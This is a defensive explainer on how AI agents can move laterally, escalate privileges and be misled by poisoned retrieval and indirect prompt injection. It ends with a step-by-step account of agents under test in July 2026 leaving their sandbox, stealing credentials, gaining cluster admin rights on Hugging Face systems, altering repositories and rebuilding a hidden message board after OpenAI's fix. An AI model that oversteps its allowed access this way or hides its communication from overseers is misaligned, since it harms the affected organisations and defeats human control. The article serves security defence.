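# Lateral movement, privilege escalation and poisoned retrieval in AI agents: how the threats work and how to defend against them

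## Agents that hold credentials and read documents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps. The model itself only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into database queries, emails, file changes or shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and returns the results to the model, which chooses the next action. Organisations use agents to answer customers, reconcile invoices, search internal records and write software.

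Most of this work requires credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity to another system), and much of it requires reading material that other people wrote. An agent can use its credentials to move from one system to the next, or use rights that nobody meant it to use, and a document planted in the material it reads can change what it does. On 1 May 2026, the US cyber-security agency CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on adopting agents, which lists privilege escalation among the risks (CISA, 2026). According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies warn that an agent with too many rights can make a single compromise more damaging.

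### One request through an agent

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find all supplier invoices more than 30 days overdue and email the list to a colleague. The agent's software puts this request in a prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool (here the invoice database) and gives the details of the query. The tool call has no effect outside the agent until the software reads it, attaches a credential for the database and sends the query. The database checks the credential and returns eleven rows. The software adds these rows to the prompt, and the model produces a second tool call for the mail system, which requires its own credential.

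Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's choice at step *t* as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *f* is the model, *p* the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ the record of all earlier actions and their results, and *M*ₜ the memory the agent keeps between sessions. The model draws its next action *a*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ and *M*ₜ. Results of earlier tool calls therefore enter the choice in the same way as the user's request, so a database row, a web page or an email can change the agent's next step. A bad input also stays in the record, where it can affect every later action.

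The database receives a query and a valid credential but not the prompt, so it cannot distinguish a query that came from the employee's request from one that came from a sentence in a document. The model does not need the credential, and the software can keep it out of the prompt by attaching it only after the model has chosen a tool. But if the credential is in a file that the agent can open with a shell command, the agent can read it and use it elsewhere.

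### Proving an identity and granting rights

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Saltzer and Schroeder drew this distinction in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defines authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the rights and that an organisation can therefore hold accountable. In the invoice example, the database first authenticates the agent and then looks up whether that identity may read invoices. An agent with a genuine credential can pass the first check and still not be authorised to read the payroll table.

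Common credentials include passwords, API keys and signed tokens. A password is a secret string that goes with an account. An API key serves the same purpose between programs. A service issues a long random string, and the client program sends it with every request, often for months or years, until somebody revokes it. A signed token is a short statement with a cryptographic signature, for example a statement that the bearer is the invoice agent and may read invoices until 3 p.m. The receiving system checks the signature to confirm that a trusted issuer made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Any of these credentials may belong to a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person (called a service principal in Microsoft's cloud).

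Most such credentials work for anyone who holds them. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, includes the use of stolen application tokens in place of a login. It also includes the use of stolen session cookies, the tokens that a browser keeps after a user logs in. These get past some forms of multi-factor authentication because the session has already been authenticated. An expiry date limits the damage from a stolen credential. Saltzer and Schroeder already described passwords that expire after a set date or number of uses, so that a compromised one would lose its value.

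### Lateral movement and privilege escalation

Lateral movement means going from one compromised system to others, usually with credentials found along the way. In ATT&CK, the term covers the techniques adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network. MITRE notes that adversaries often have to pass through several systems and accounts to reach their target. They may install tools to do this, or use legitimate credentials and the network's ordinary tools, which can be harder to notice. For example, an intruder on a receptionist's laptop might find a saved password for the office's shared file server, and on that server a maintenance script containing the payroll database password. Each login is valid, but the office lacks a rule against leaving reusable passwords where other accounts can read them.

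Privilege escalation means obtaining or using rights beyond those granted for the task. According to MITRE, adversaries do this by exploiting system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The rights gained can fall short of full administrator rights. CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)*, which reproduces the ATT&CK definitions, also lists user accounts with access to one specific system or function. For example, a travel-booking assistant might have a service account that can edit the membership of staff groups. If the assistant adds its own account to the group that approves payments, it has escalated its privileges without exploiting any software flaw. Many cloud platforms offer similar routes by design, because administrators can let a service account request temporary roles or act as another account.

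Lateral movement concerns how many systems are reached, while privilege escalation concerns the rights held on them, and one often leads to the other. ATT&CK's definitions assume an adversary, which is too narrow for agents because an agent can take exactly the same steps with nobody hostile behind it. An agent can also exceed its task while staying within its account's technical permissions, so that every system it touches accepts the request. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* entry in ATLAS, a companion catalogue for AI systems, describes agents as potentially valuable targets for intruders because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

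### How an agent retrieves documents

A language model's knowledge is limited to its training data, which does not include an organisation's internal files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the missing information by fetching passages relevant to a question and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced RAG in 2020. The collection a RAG system searches is called its corpus.

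Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual sequence. Software first splits the documents into passages, or chunks. Large chunks tend to bury the relevant point and small ones break up its meaning, so the size is a compromise. An embedding model then converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings receive vectors that lie close together. All of this happens before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, the same procedure turns it into a vector *q*, and the system compares *q* with the vector *d* of each stored chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

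cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Many systems use a second model, called a reranker, to order the best candidates more precisely. Finally, the software copies the top *k* chunks into the prompt next to the question.

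Suppose an employee asks how long he has to file a travel claim, and the corpus contains three passages. The scores are invented.

| Passage | Origin | Similarity | In the prompt if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 90 days to file a travel claim." | Staff wiki, which every employee can edit | 0.91 | Yes |
| "Travel expenses must reach Finance within 30 days of return." | Finance handbook | 0.86 | Yes |
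| "Visitors may park behind the main building." | Office guide | 0.14 | No |

The wiki passage ranks first because its wording is closer to the question. The handbook has the rule in force, but the score measures only closeness of meaning, not truth, date or authority. The model receives both passages and may well answer "90 days".

The wrong passage here could be an honest mistake, but writing one on purpose is poisoning the corpus. Mu and colleagues give two conditions for poisoning to succeed, which attacks such as PoisonedRAG are designed to meet. The passage must score high enough for the system to retrieve it, and once in the prompt it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. To meet these conditions, an attacker needs permission to add or edit a document but doesn't need access to the model.

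### The confused deputy and least privilege

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges induces to use them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

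Every component had worked as designed. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission attached to the compiler itself, and being unable to specify which one to use for a particular file. He rejects the obvious fixes because checking for the name of the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would obstruct people with legitimate access to it. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, the compiler would hold another for the statistics file, and a file name alone would not be enough to open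 any file.

An agent with a broad service account is in much the same position as the compiler. If the finance agent's account can read the salary table, an employee who isn't allowed to read it can ask the agent for a colleague's pay. The database authenticates the service account, confirms that it has permission and returns the figure.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the rights its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder, who included it among eight design principles, argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a right. The Tymshare compiler broke the rule because it needed to write only one file but could write to a whole directory. A narrower permission would have protected the billing records, but a user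 could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it as the destination. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but doesn't stop it from being tricked into misusing the rights it still has.

Two of the other principles also apply directly to agents. Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object, which for an agent means every tool call. Fail-safe defaults means listing what a program may do and refusing everything else. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate and draws complaints, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

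### Instructions in the material an agent reads

A document can misdirect an agent, whereas Hardy's compiler needed a user to give it the name of the billing file. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in material the agent reads, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. The term goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Greshake and colleagues. Until then, they write, people had assumed that an attacker would type into the system directly. They placed their instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat function, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion engines. The consequences they described included data theft and self-spreading "worms".

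The models of 2023 are long out of use, but newer models have the same underlying weakness. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruitment system scores CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. He compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it processes the whole prompt as one sequence and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anybody will ever fully remove the flaw. He recommends safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can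 do, and endorses the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

Not every instruction in a document is an attack, since a user may ask an agent to carry out the steps in a file. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection as cases where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This is more precise than searching for suspicious phrases, but applying it requires knowing which input caused an action, which they concede has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. For now, defences can only approximate this definition, so David C's advice to limit the consequences of an injection still applies.

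### Whose agent, and who is misleading it

What a defender can do depends on who controls the agent and where the harmful action originates. Three situations need separate treatment.

An outsider may mislead an organisation's own agent, as in the CV example. The organisation has the widest range of defences in this case because it controls the model, the prompt, the tools, the credentials and usually the corpus. It can vet documents before they enter the corpus, choose a model that is harder to mislead, disable powerful tools while the agent reads outside material, and check each tool call against the permissions of the person who made the request.

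An attacker may instead use an agent to attack the organisation. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, discuss this use separately from threats to the agents themselves, and note that it can extend to fully automated attack chains. The defender has no influence over such an agent's prompt or tools, and measures against prompt injection do not help because the agent is doing what its operator wants. The remaining defences are the same as for any intruder: strong authentication, short-lived credentials, patched software, separated networks, monitoring and quick revocation.

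An agent may also exceed its authority while pursuing its assigned task. For example, if the finance agent cannot open a table it needs for a report, it might find an administrator's password in a shared folder and use it. No attacker is involved, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions will find none. Better training may make such behaviour rarer. Other defences work regardless of why the agent took the step: permissions enforced outside the model, an isolated environment, human approval for consequential steps and a reliable way to stop the agent.

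One event can fall under two of these descriptions. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI was dealing with agents that had overstepped, while Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder. Access logs alone often won't show which description applies, because a valid credential and a well-formed query look the same whatever prompted them. David C advises operators to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output alongside its tool calls. An investigator can then search that record for a passage that misled the agent, or establish that there was none.

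## Mapping what an agent can reach

Before choosing controls, a defender needs to list everything the agent could reach if it were misled or overstepped. Security engineers call this reach the blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorisation decision. The blast radius depends on what the agent can do with its credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools and delegated tokens, and on which services will act on its behalf. A prompt that tells the agent to leave the production database alone removes none of these capabilities. A list of the tools in the prompt is also incomplete, because it omits capabilities the agent gets from the machine it runs on.

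### Drawing up the inventory

The inventory begins with the identities an agent can use. An agent usually has its own service account, but it may also have access to a token an employee passed to it, the cloud role of its host machine, and any login a developer left active in its working environment. The defender should compile this list from the identity system and the host, since the agent's builders may remember only the account they created for it.

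The defender then lists the tools and resources each identity can reach, recording read and write access separately. This access often goes far beyond what the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises the open issues in one code repository. The agent needs two read-only tools on that repository. But if the user logs in with an older type of GitHub token with general repository access, the agent gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 with write access, and can use them on every repository the user can access.

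The third step of the inventory is to list the places where the agent can read credentials. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on intruders who use an agent's own tools to collect credentials (MITRE, 2026). It lists document stores, code repositories, email, chat services and note-taking programs as likely places to find them. Each credential found is another identity with its own tools and resources, so the defender has to repeat the first two steps for it, and continue until no new credentials turn up.

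Finally, the defender lists the stores the agent can read or write to (wikis, ticket queues, shared folders, repositories, its own memory) and the people and other agents who read or write to them. The list includes stores the agent can only read, because anyone who can write to those can influence the agent.

People belong on the list because they can link two systems. MITRE records a test in which researchers got Lenovo's customer-service chatbot to write a reply containing active web content. When an employee opened the chat transcript, the content ran in their browser and sent their session cookie to the researchers, who could have used it to enter the support platform as that employee. The chat page should have made the model's output harmless before displaying it. An inventory of the chatbot's own permissions would not have revealed this route.

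### The access graph

The inventory is easier to search as a directed graph. Each identity, agent, tool, store, credential and person is a node, and an edge from A to B means that control of A gives control of B or influence over it. Siu and colleagues use a similar structure, which they write as

*G* = (**S**, **R**), with **R** ⊆ **S** × **S**

Here **S** is the set of users, agents and resources, and **R** is the set of permitted pairs. Each pair (*s*₁, *s*₂) in **R** is an edge, meaning that *s*₁ may access or influence *s*₂. In the paper's example, a user has an edge to her own calendar but not to a colleague's. The agent is also a node. If it has edges to both calendars, a path leads from the user through the agent to the colleague's calendar, which the user has no direct permission to open.

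Lateral movement is a path through this graph. The set of nodes that someone can reach from a starting point *s* is

Reach(*s*) = { *v* : a directed path leads from *s* to *v* }

We can calculate the set of nodes reachable from *s* by starting with *s*, adding every node that an edge from *s* leads to, and repeating this for each newly added node until a round adds nothing new. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, reports that graph-based research measures the scope of an attack similarly, as all the resources a subject can access in a permission graph.

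An agent's access to a store usually produces two edges. One leads from the agent to the store, because whoever controls the agent can obtain the contents. The other leads back to the agent, because text in the store can change what the agent does next. A conventional permissions review records only the first edge.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs separate, one showing the authority that parties have delegated to one another and one showing where content came from and where it can flow. A tool appears in both because it requires authorisation and is a source of untrusted text. Defenders need the graphs separate to decide whether to allow a particular call, but they have to combine them to find attack paths, because an attack can alternate between the two. Labelling each edge in the combined graph as control or influence preserves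 the distinction and shows how the edge can be removed. A defender removes a control edge by withdrawing a right, and an influence edge by stopping the agent from reading the material or having someone vet it first.

### One hostile ticket

A hypothetical company has two agents. The support agent answers tickets that anyone outside the company can submit, and writes solutions to common problems on the staff wiki. The operations agent follows maintenance instructions on the wiki and can deploy code. An on-call engineer uses the same wiki and can also deploy code.

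| From | To | Reason for the edge | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Support agent | The agent reads tickets | Influence |
| Support agent | Customer database | Its account can query the records | Control |
| Support agent | Reply mailbox | Its account can write to customers | Control |
| Support agent | Staff wiki | Its account can edit pages | Control |
| Staff wiki | Operations agent | The agent reads maintenance pages | Influence |
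| Staff wiki | On-call engineer | The engineer reads the same pages | Influence |
| Operations agent | Deployment service | Its token can start a deployment | Control |
| On-call engineer | Deployment service | The engineer's login can do the same | Control |
| Deployment service | Production servers | It installs code on them | Control |
| Production servers | Payment key | A settings file contains the key | Control |
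| Payment key | Payment account | The key is enough to log in | Control |

To stay small, the example leaves out some return edges, such as the influence of the deployment service's status messages on the operations agent.

Starting from the hostile ticket, the first round adds the support agent. The second adds the customer database, the reply mailbox and the wiki, and the third adds the operations agent and the engineer. The next four rounds add the deployment service, the production servers, the payment key and the payment account, one at a time. The ticket can therefore reach ten nodes, and the payment account is seven steps away.

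If the company removes the support agent's permission to edit the wiki, the count falls to three: the support agent, the customer database and the reply mailbox. Removing a different edge may reduce the count far less.

| Edge removed | Nodes reachable from the ticket |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Staff wiki to operations agent | 9 |
| Production servers to payment key | 8 |
| Support agent to staff wiki | 3 |

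Stopping the operations agent from reading the wiki puts only that agent out of reach, because the path through the engineer still leads to the deployment service. Moving the payment key out of the settings file protects the payment account but leaves the servers exposed. The support agent's wiki permission matters most because every path to the deployment service runs through it. The company could keep part of the feature by having the support agent write drafts to a separate area that neither the operations agent nor the engineer treats as instructions. An employee could then move the good drafts to the wiki.

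Counting nodes gives a mailbox the same weight as a payment account, so the defender should also mark the few nodes whose loss would be serious and search backwards from them. In the example, searching backwards from the payment account leads to the wiki, and so to everyone who can edit it. If all 400 employees of a company can edit the wiki, an attacker has 400 more possible starting points, and a stolen password for any of those accounts would work as well as a hostile ticket.

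No network diagram would show the path from the ticket to the deployment service. A firewall may correctly block all traffic between the helpdesk and the deployment service, but the support agent is allowed to connect to the helpdesk and the wiki, and the operations agent to the wiki and the deployment service. The attacker's text passes through the wiki as ordinary content, and the operations agent acts on it with a valid token, as a confused deputy. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) observes that conventional malware moves by exploiting networks, stealing credentials or abusing trust between systems, whereas malicious prompts can spread through shared data stores, messaging channels and the broad permissions that agents commonly have. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a smaller case on a phone, where one agent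 reads text messages and another manages the settings. A hostile message leads the first agent to pass a request to the second, which is allowed to remove applications.

Influence edges are less certain than control edges, because a model may ignore the hostile text and an engineer may notice that a wiki page is odd. Even unlikely edges belong on the map, perhaps with a note of what makes them unlikely, because an attacker can try many times. Suppose that hostile text misleads each of the two agents one time in ten, and that the two events are independent. A single ticket then gets past both agents one time in a hundred, but someone who submits 300 tickets has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. Submitting tickets takes almost no effort, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better than these invented rates suggest.

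### Checking the map against threat lists

Defenders can use published threat lists to find edges missing from their inventory. The open-source security community OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and vendors. Its ten entries are broad classes of risk. *Identity and Privilege Abuse*, for instance, covers agents that unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak inherited credentials, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes the entries as responses to real incidents. It names a case for six of the ten, but none for *Identity and Privilege Abuse*, *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication* or *Cascading Failures*, the entries closest to the spread of an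 attack between systems. The list works well as a set of questions for a first review, but its entries are too broad for a defender to work out from them which edges to draw.

ATLAS is more detailed. It describes individual techniques, groups them under 16 tactics (the attacker's immediate aims) and breaks recorded cases into steps, each linked to the next. A defender can compare such a case with the map to see whether the same path exists. Every technique also has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and the other ratings are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". In the July 2026 version, MITRE rates collecting credentials through an agent's tools as Demonstrated and poisoning data sources that an agent's tools read as Feasible. These ratings help defenders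 decide what to fix first, but they do not justify leaving an edge off the map, because they concern the published evidence and not the defender's own system.

The catalogue also changes quickly. It had no lateral movement tactic until October 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Anyone who checks a map against the catalogue should record which version they used.

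Brodt and colleagues instead arrange attacks by stage. They use "promptware" for prompts that make an application's language model behave like malware, and divide a promptware attack into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on the objective. Persistence means the instructions survive beyond one session, for example in a document the application retrieves again later. Command and control means the attacker can send new instructions over time. None of the attacks in their collection includes every stage.

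They apply this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their counts of attacks with four or more stages differ. The abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15, while the incident-by-incident table adds up to 22, seven from 2024 and 15 from 2025–26. Lateral movement occurs in 11 of the 36 cases. None of the three cases from 2023 involves it, compared with three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025–26. The often-quoted figure of eight covers only the last period.

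The rise from a quarter of the cases to 38% is based on small numbers, and the collection consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. These cases show that agents in commercial products can carry an attack from one system to another, but not how often this happens. The routes are more useful for mapping than the totals. The table lists abuse of permissions as the route in four of the 11 cases. Most of the other attacks spread through something several systems shared, such as email, a code repository or a processing pipeline. In the Morris II demonstration of March 2024, for example, email assistants copied hostile instructions into the messages they sent, which exposed the recipients' assistants to the same instructions.

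The three lists overlap, but each has gaps that another fills.

| Part of the map | OWASP Top 10 | ATLAS | Promptware kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text that the agent reads | Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial access |
| Credentials within reach | Identity and Privilege Abuse | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | No stage of its own |
| Stores that keep hostile text | Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Persistence |
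| Links to other agents | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Lateral Movement (a tactic) | Lateral movement |
| Tools that change after adoption | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | No stage of its own |
| Flaws in the software | Unexpected Code Execution | Escape to Host | Conventional exploits excluded |

The kill chain has no stage for gaining credentials because it uses "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking, or getting a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. In the invented company, a hostile ticket could lead to a deployment without any jailbreak, since the operations agent normally deploys code. A defender who used only the kill chain could therefore check every stage and still overlook an account with far too many rights.

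### Where maps go wrong

Inherited rights are a common source of missing edges. An agent's account may belong to a group inside another group that was given access to the payroll years ago. Logs are little help in finding such rights because accounts use so few of their permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. An attacker could use any of the unused permissions, so the defender has to build the map from what administrators have granted rather than from observed behaviour. Some permissions are indirect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an agent that cannot delete a stored backup directly may still be able to do so indirectly, so services that issue or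 delegate credentials deserve particular attention.

Forgotten secrets are harder to find, since nobody keeps a list of them. A developer may have pasted a key into a chat message or an old ticket, where an agent with search access can read it. Secret scanners can recognise keys with a standard format but may miss a password in the middle of a sentence. Even when a scan finds an old key, its owner may no longer know what it opens. Unless the defender revokes the key, they have to assume it opens everything its owner could once reach.

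Maps also go out of date. In the invented company, one team might have given the support agent its wiki permission in March, and another might have connected the operations agent to the wiki in September. Each change would look harmless to the team that made it, but together they create the path. A tool can also change without anyone in the organisation touching it. MITRE uses the term "rug pull" for a component whose publisher gains users with a legitimate version and later pushes a malicious update, and rates the technique as Realized. It notes that organisations tend to examine a component most closely when they first consider it. The map therefore needs updating whenever a tool, a permission or the readership of a shared store changes. Fixing the version of each tool prevents at least the silent changes to software that runs locally.

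Software flaws create unintended edges that are missing from the map. MITRE records a test of an agent built with Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft software framework. The agent had permission to use a search tool that treated part of the search request as program code, so researchers who could only chat with the agent could run their own programs on its host. A map would have shown a single edge from this agent to a search index, but the flaw added an edge to the host machine and every credential readable there. Defenders cannot list unknown flaws, but they can ask what an attacker would gain by taking over the whole machine that each node runs on, and they can keep valuable credentials off machines that process outside text.

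A map can also contain paths that no attack could follow in practice. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), which uses a graph to find risky combinations of permissions across several agents, treats a positive result as a reason to review the configuration, not as proof that an attack can run from end to end. Defenders can test a map by comparing it with a record of what the agents actually do. The system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* builds such a record as a graph while the agents run, adding a node for every tool call and an edge from a document store to an agent whenever the agent retrieves something from it. The map is wrong if it lacks an edge that appears in this record, but an edge that appears only on the map may be one that nobody has used yet.

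## How agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing moved through Hugging Face's systems. They went from a program that processes datasets on its model-sharing platform to several groups of internal servers, its private network and its source code. This is the best-documented case of lateral movement by autonomous agents, because both companies published detailed accounts and outside researchers studied the agents' own records.

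According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents left their test environment through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied their software packages.

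Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that took over a processing worker, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through that timeline one credential at a time. Delinea sells credential-management products, so it has an interest in emphasising credentials, but it takes its facts from Hugging Face.

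Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agents had taken over as a base, so the total excludes any the logs missed. Most of the actions failed. Delinea counts 271, or 1.5%, in the three phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems.

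### From exposed tokens to a worker's credentials

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the platform. The tokens were still valid, and the agent confirmed that the accounts had write access, so the agents could publish datasets as those users. If Hugging Face had scanned public datasets for tokens and revoked any it found, these would not have worked.

Hugging Face uses programs called workers to process the datasets that people upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return its own settings, which included cloud keys and a fixed database password. The worker acted as a confused deputy because it used its own access to read settings for an uploader who wasn't allowed to see them. Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses had blocked earlier attempts to make the worker fetch its credentials over the network,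 but the list did not apply to files on the worker's own machine. A rule confining the worker to the uploaded files would have blocked the request, and short-lived credentials would have made the settings less useful to the agent.

Twenty-six minutes after the first disclosure, the agents posted the stolen credentials on a message board they shared. That evening, one of them used the password to log in to an internal database, which accepted it because the password had no expiry date and the database did not check where the login came from. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had changed the data or copied it in bulk. By the time of that login, the agents were also running their own commands on workers, eventually on 41 of them.

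### From one machine to several clusters

The workers run on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. Each machine is called a node, and a group of nodes managed together is called a cluster. Each node has its own cloud identity, which usually has more rights than the programs running on the node.

An agent that controlled a worker got the node's credentials from the cloud's metadata service, which supplies temporary credentials to programs running on a machine. The service responded because the request came from the node. Hugging Face has since blocked all its workloads from accessing the service, a change that Delinea considers the most effective single step for breaking the attack chain.

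The cluster then accepted the agent as the node. The agent asked it for new tokens for a storage driver, a program that connects disks to the machines. Nodes have legitimate reasons to request such tokens, so the cluster issued them, valid for 24 hours. The driver's account could start new containers (isolated program environments) anywhere in the cluster, which is far more access than attaching disks should require. Hugging Face also had no admission rule against privileged containers, which can open the files and processes of the machine they run on. The agent gained full control of the node. A narrower role for the driver or an admission rule would have blocked requests to start such containers.

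Between 20:23 and 21:32 on 11 July, the agent read the cluster's stored secrets. One object contained 136 keys, and a single permission gave access to all of them. Hugging Face wrote of this read in the timeline, "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it." If each program could have read only the keys it needed, the agent would have had to get past a separate check for each additional key.

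One of the 136 keys belonged to a connector, an internal service that gives access to clusters. Hugging Face had used the same connector credential on many clusters and placed it in Kubernetes' group of unrestricted administrators. According to Delinea, the agent used it to gain administrator rights on two clusters within one second. If each cluster had had its own credential, the stolen one would have worked on only one cluster, and a limited role would have blocked administrative requests even there. OpenAI writes that the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrative access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

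### The private network and the source code

Another of the 136 keys allowed new devices to join Hugging Face's private network. The agents used it 181 times to enrol devices, mostly from the outside sandbox. The network accepted these devices because the key carried a label meant for automated build systems, and the network's rules let any device with that label reach the internal build network. A key that worked only once, or only from Hugging Face's own build machines, would have stopped nearly all of these enrolments. Hugging Face has since announced stricter checks on where its tokens are used.

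Once inside the network, the agents got past the network restrictions around the source code and used a stolen key for the code-hosting service to download four private repositories. On 13 July, they also changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change) and started the repository's automated build. The key's permissions allowed all of this. A read-only key would have prevented the changes, and requiring an employee's approval would have delayed the build. The draft was closed without being merged, and nothing from it reached production.

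### Requests that the systems refused

One GPT-5.6 Sol agent made much less progress. It ran code on a different worker and obtained the temporary credentials of that worker's node, which let it read only the node itself and the worker's container. The cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. The agent that reached the other clusters started with the same kind of credential but got further by having the cluster issue tokens for a more powerful account. OpenAI does not say whether the two nodes had identical rights. Limiting a node's own permissions evidently helps, but defenders also have to limit which other identities the node can obtain.

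Delinea lists other controls that blocked the agents. The cloud provider rejected every call that would have changed something, although the agent had marked the destructive ones as dry runs, which test a permission without carrying out the action. The systems also denied 84 operations on the credential store and cluster keys. The agents could not reach the platform's main database because it accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses. These controls did not depend on anyone noticing the intrusion, which mattered because Hugging Face's monitoring had detected the attack but failed to alert the on-call team. According to Delinea, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets of benchmark solutions.

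### The shared credential inside OpenAI

The agents had already escalated their privileges inside OpenAI two weeks earlier. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential so that they could install packages. In May, agents began using this credential to leave notes for one another in files on the server, which didn't require a software flaw.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential, which had only ordinary access, and a flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator token. With it, they created permanent administrator accounts, and from then until 4 July they could run commands as the service itself. Because many workloads shared the credential, any of them could have done the same, and OpenAI could not revoke it for one workload without cutting off the others.

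OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after an earlier alert, but investigated after the server failed on 4 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents rebuilt the message board by a different method two days after the repair. They wrote messages into directory names, which required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Separate credentials would have helped OpenAI tell the agents apart, but it would also have needed a server that hid each workload's activity from the others.

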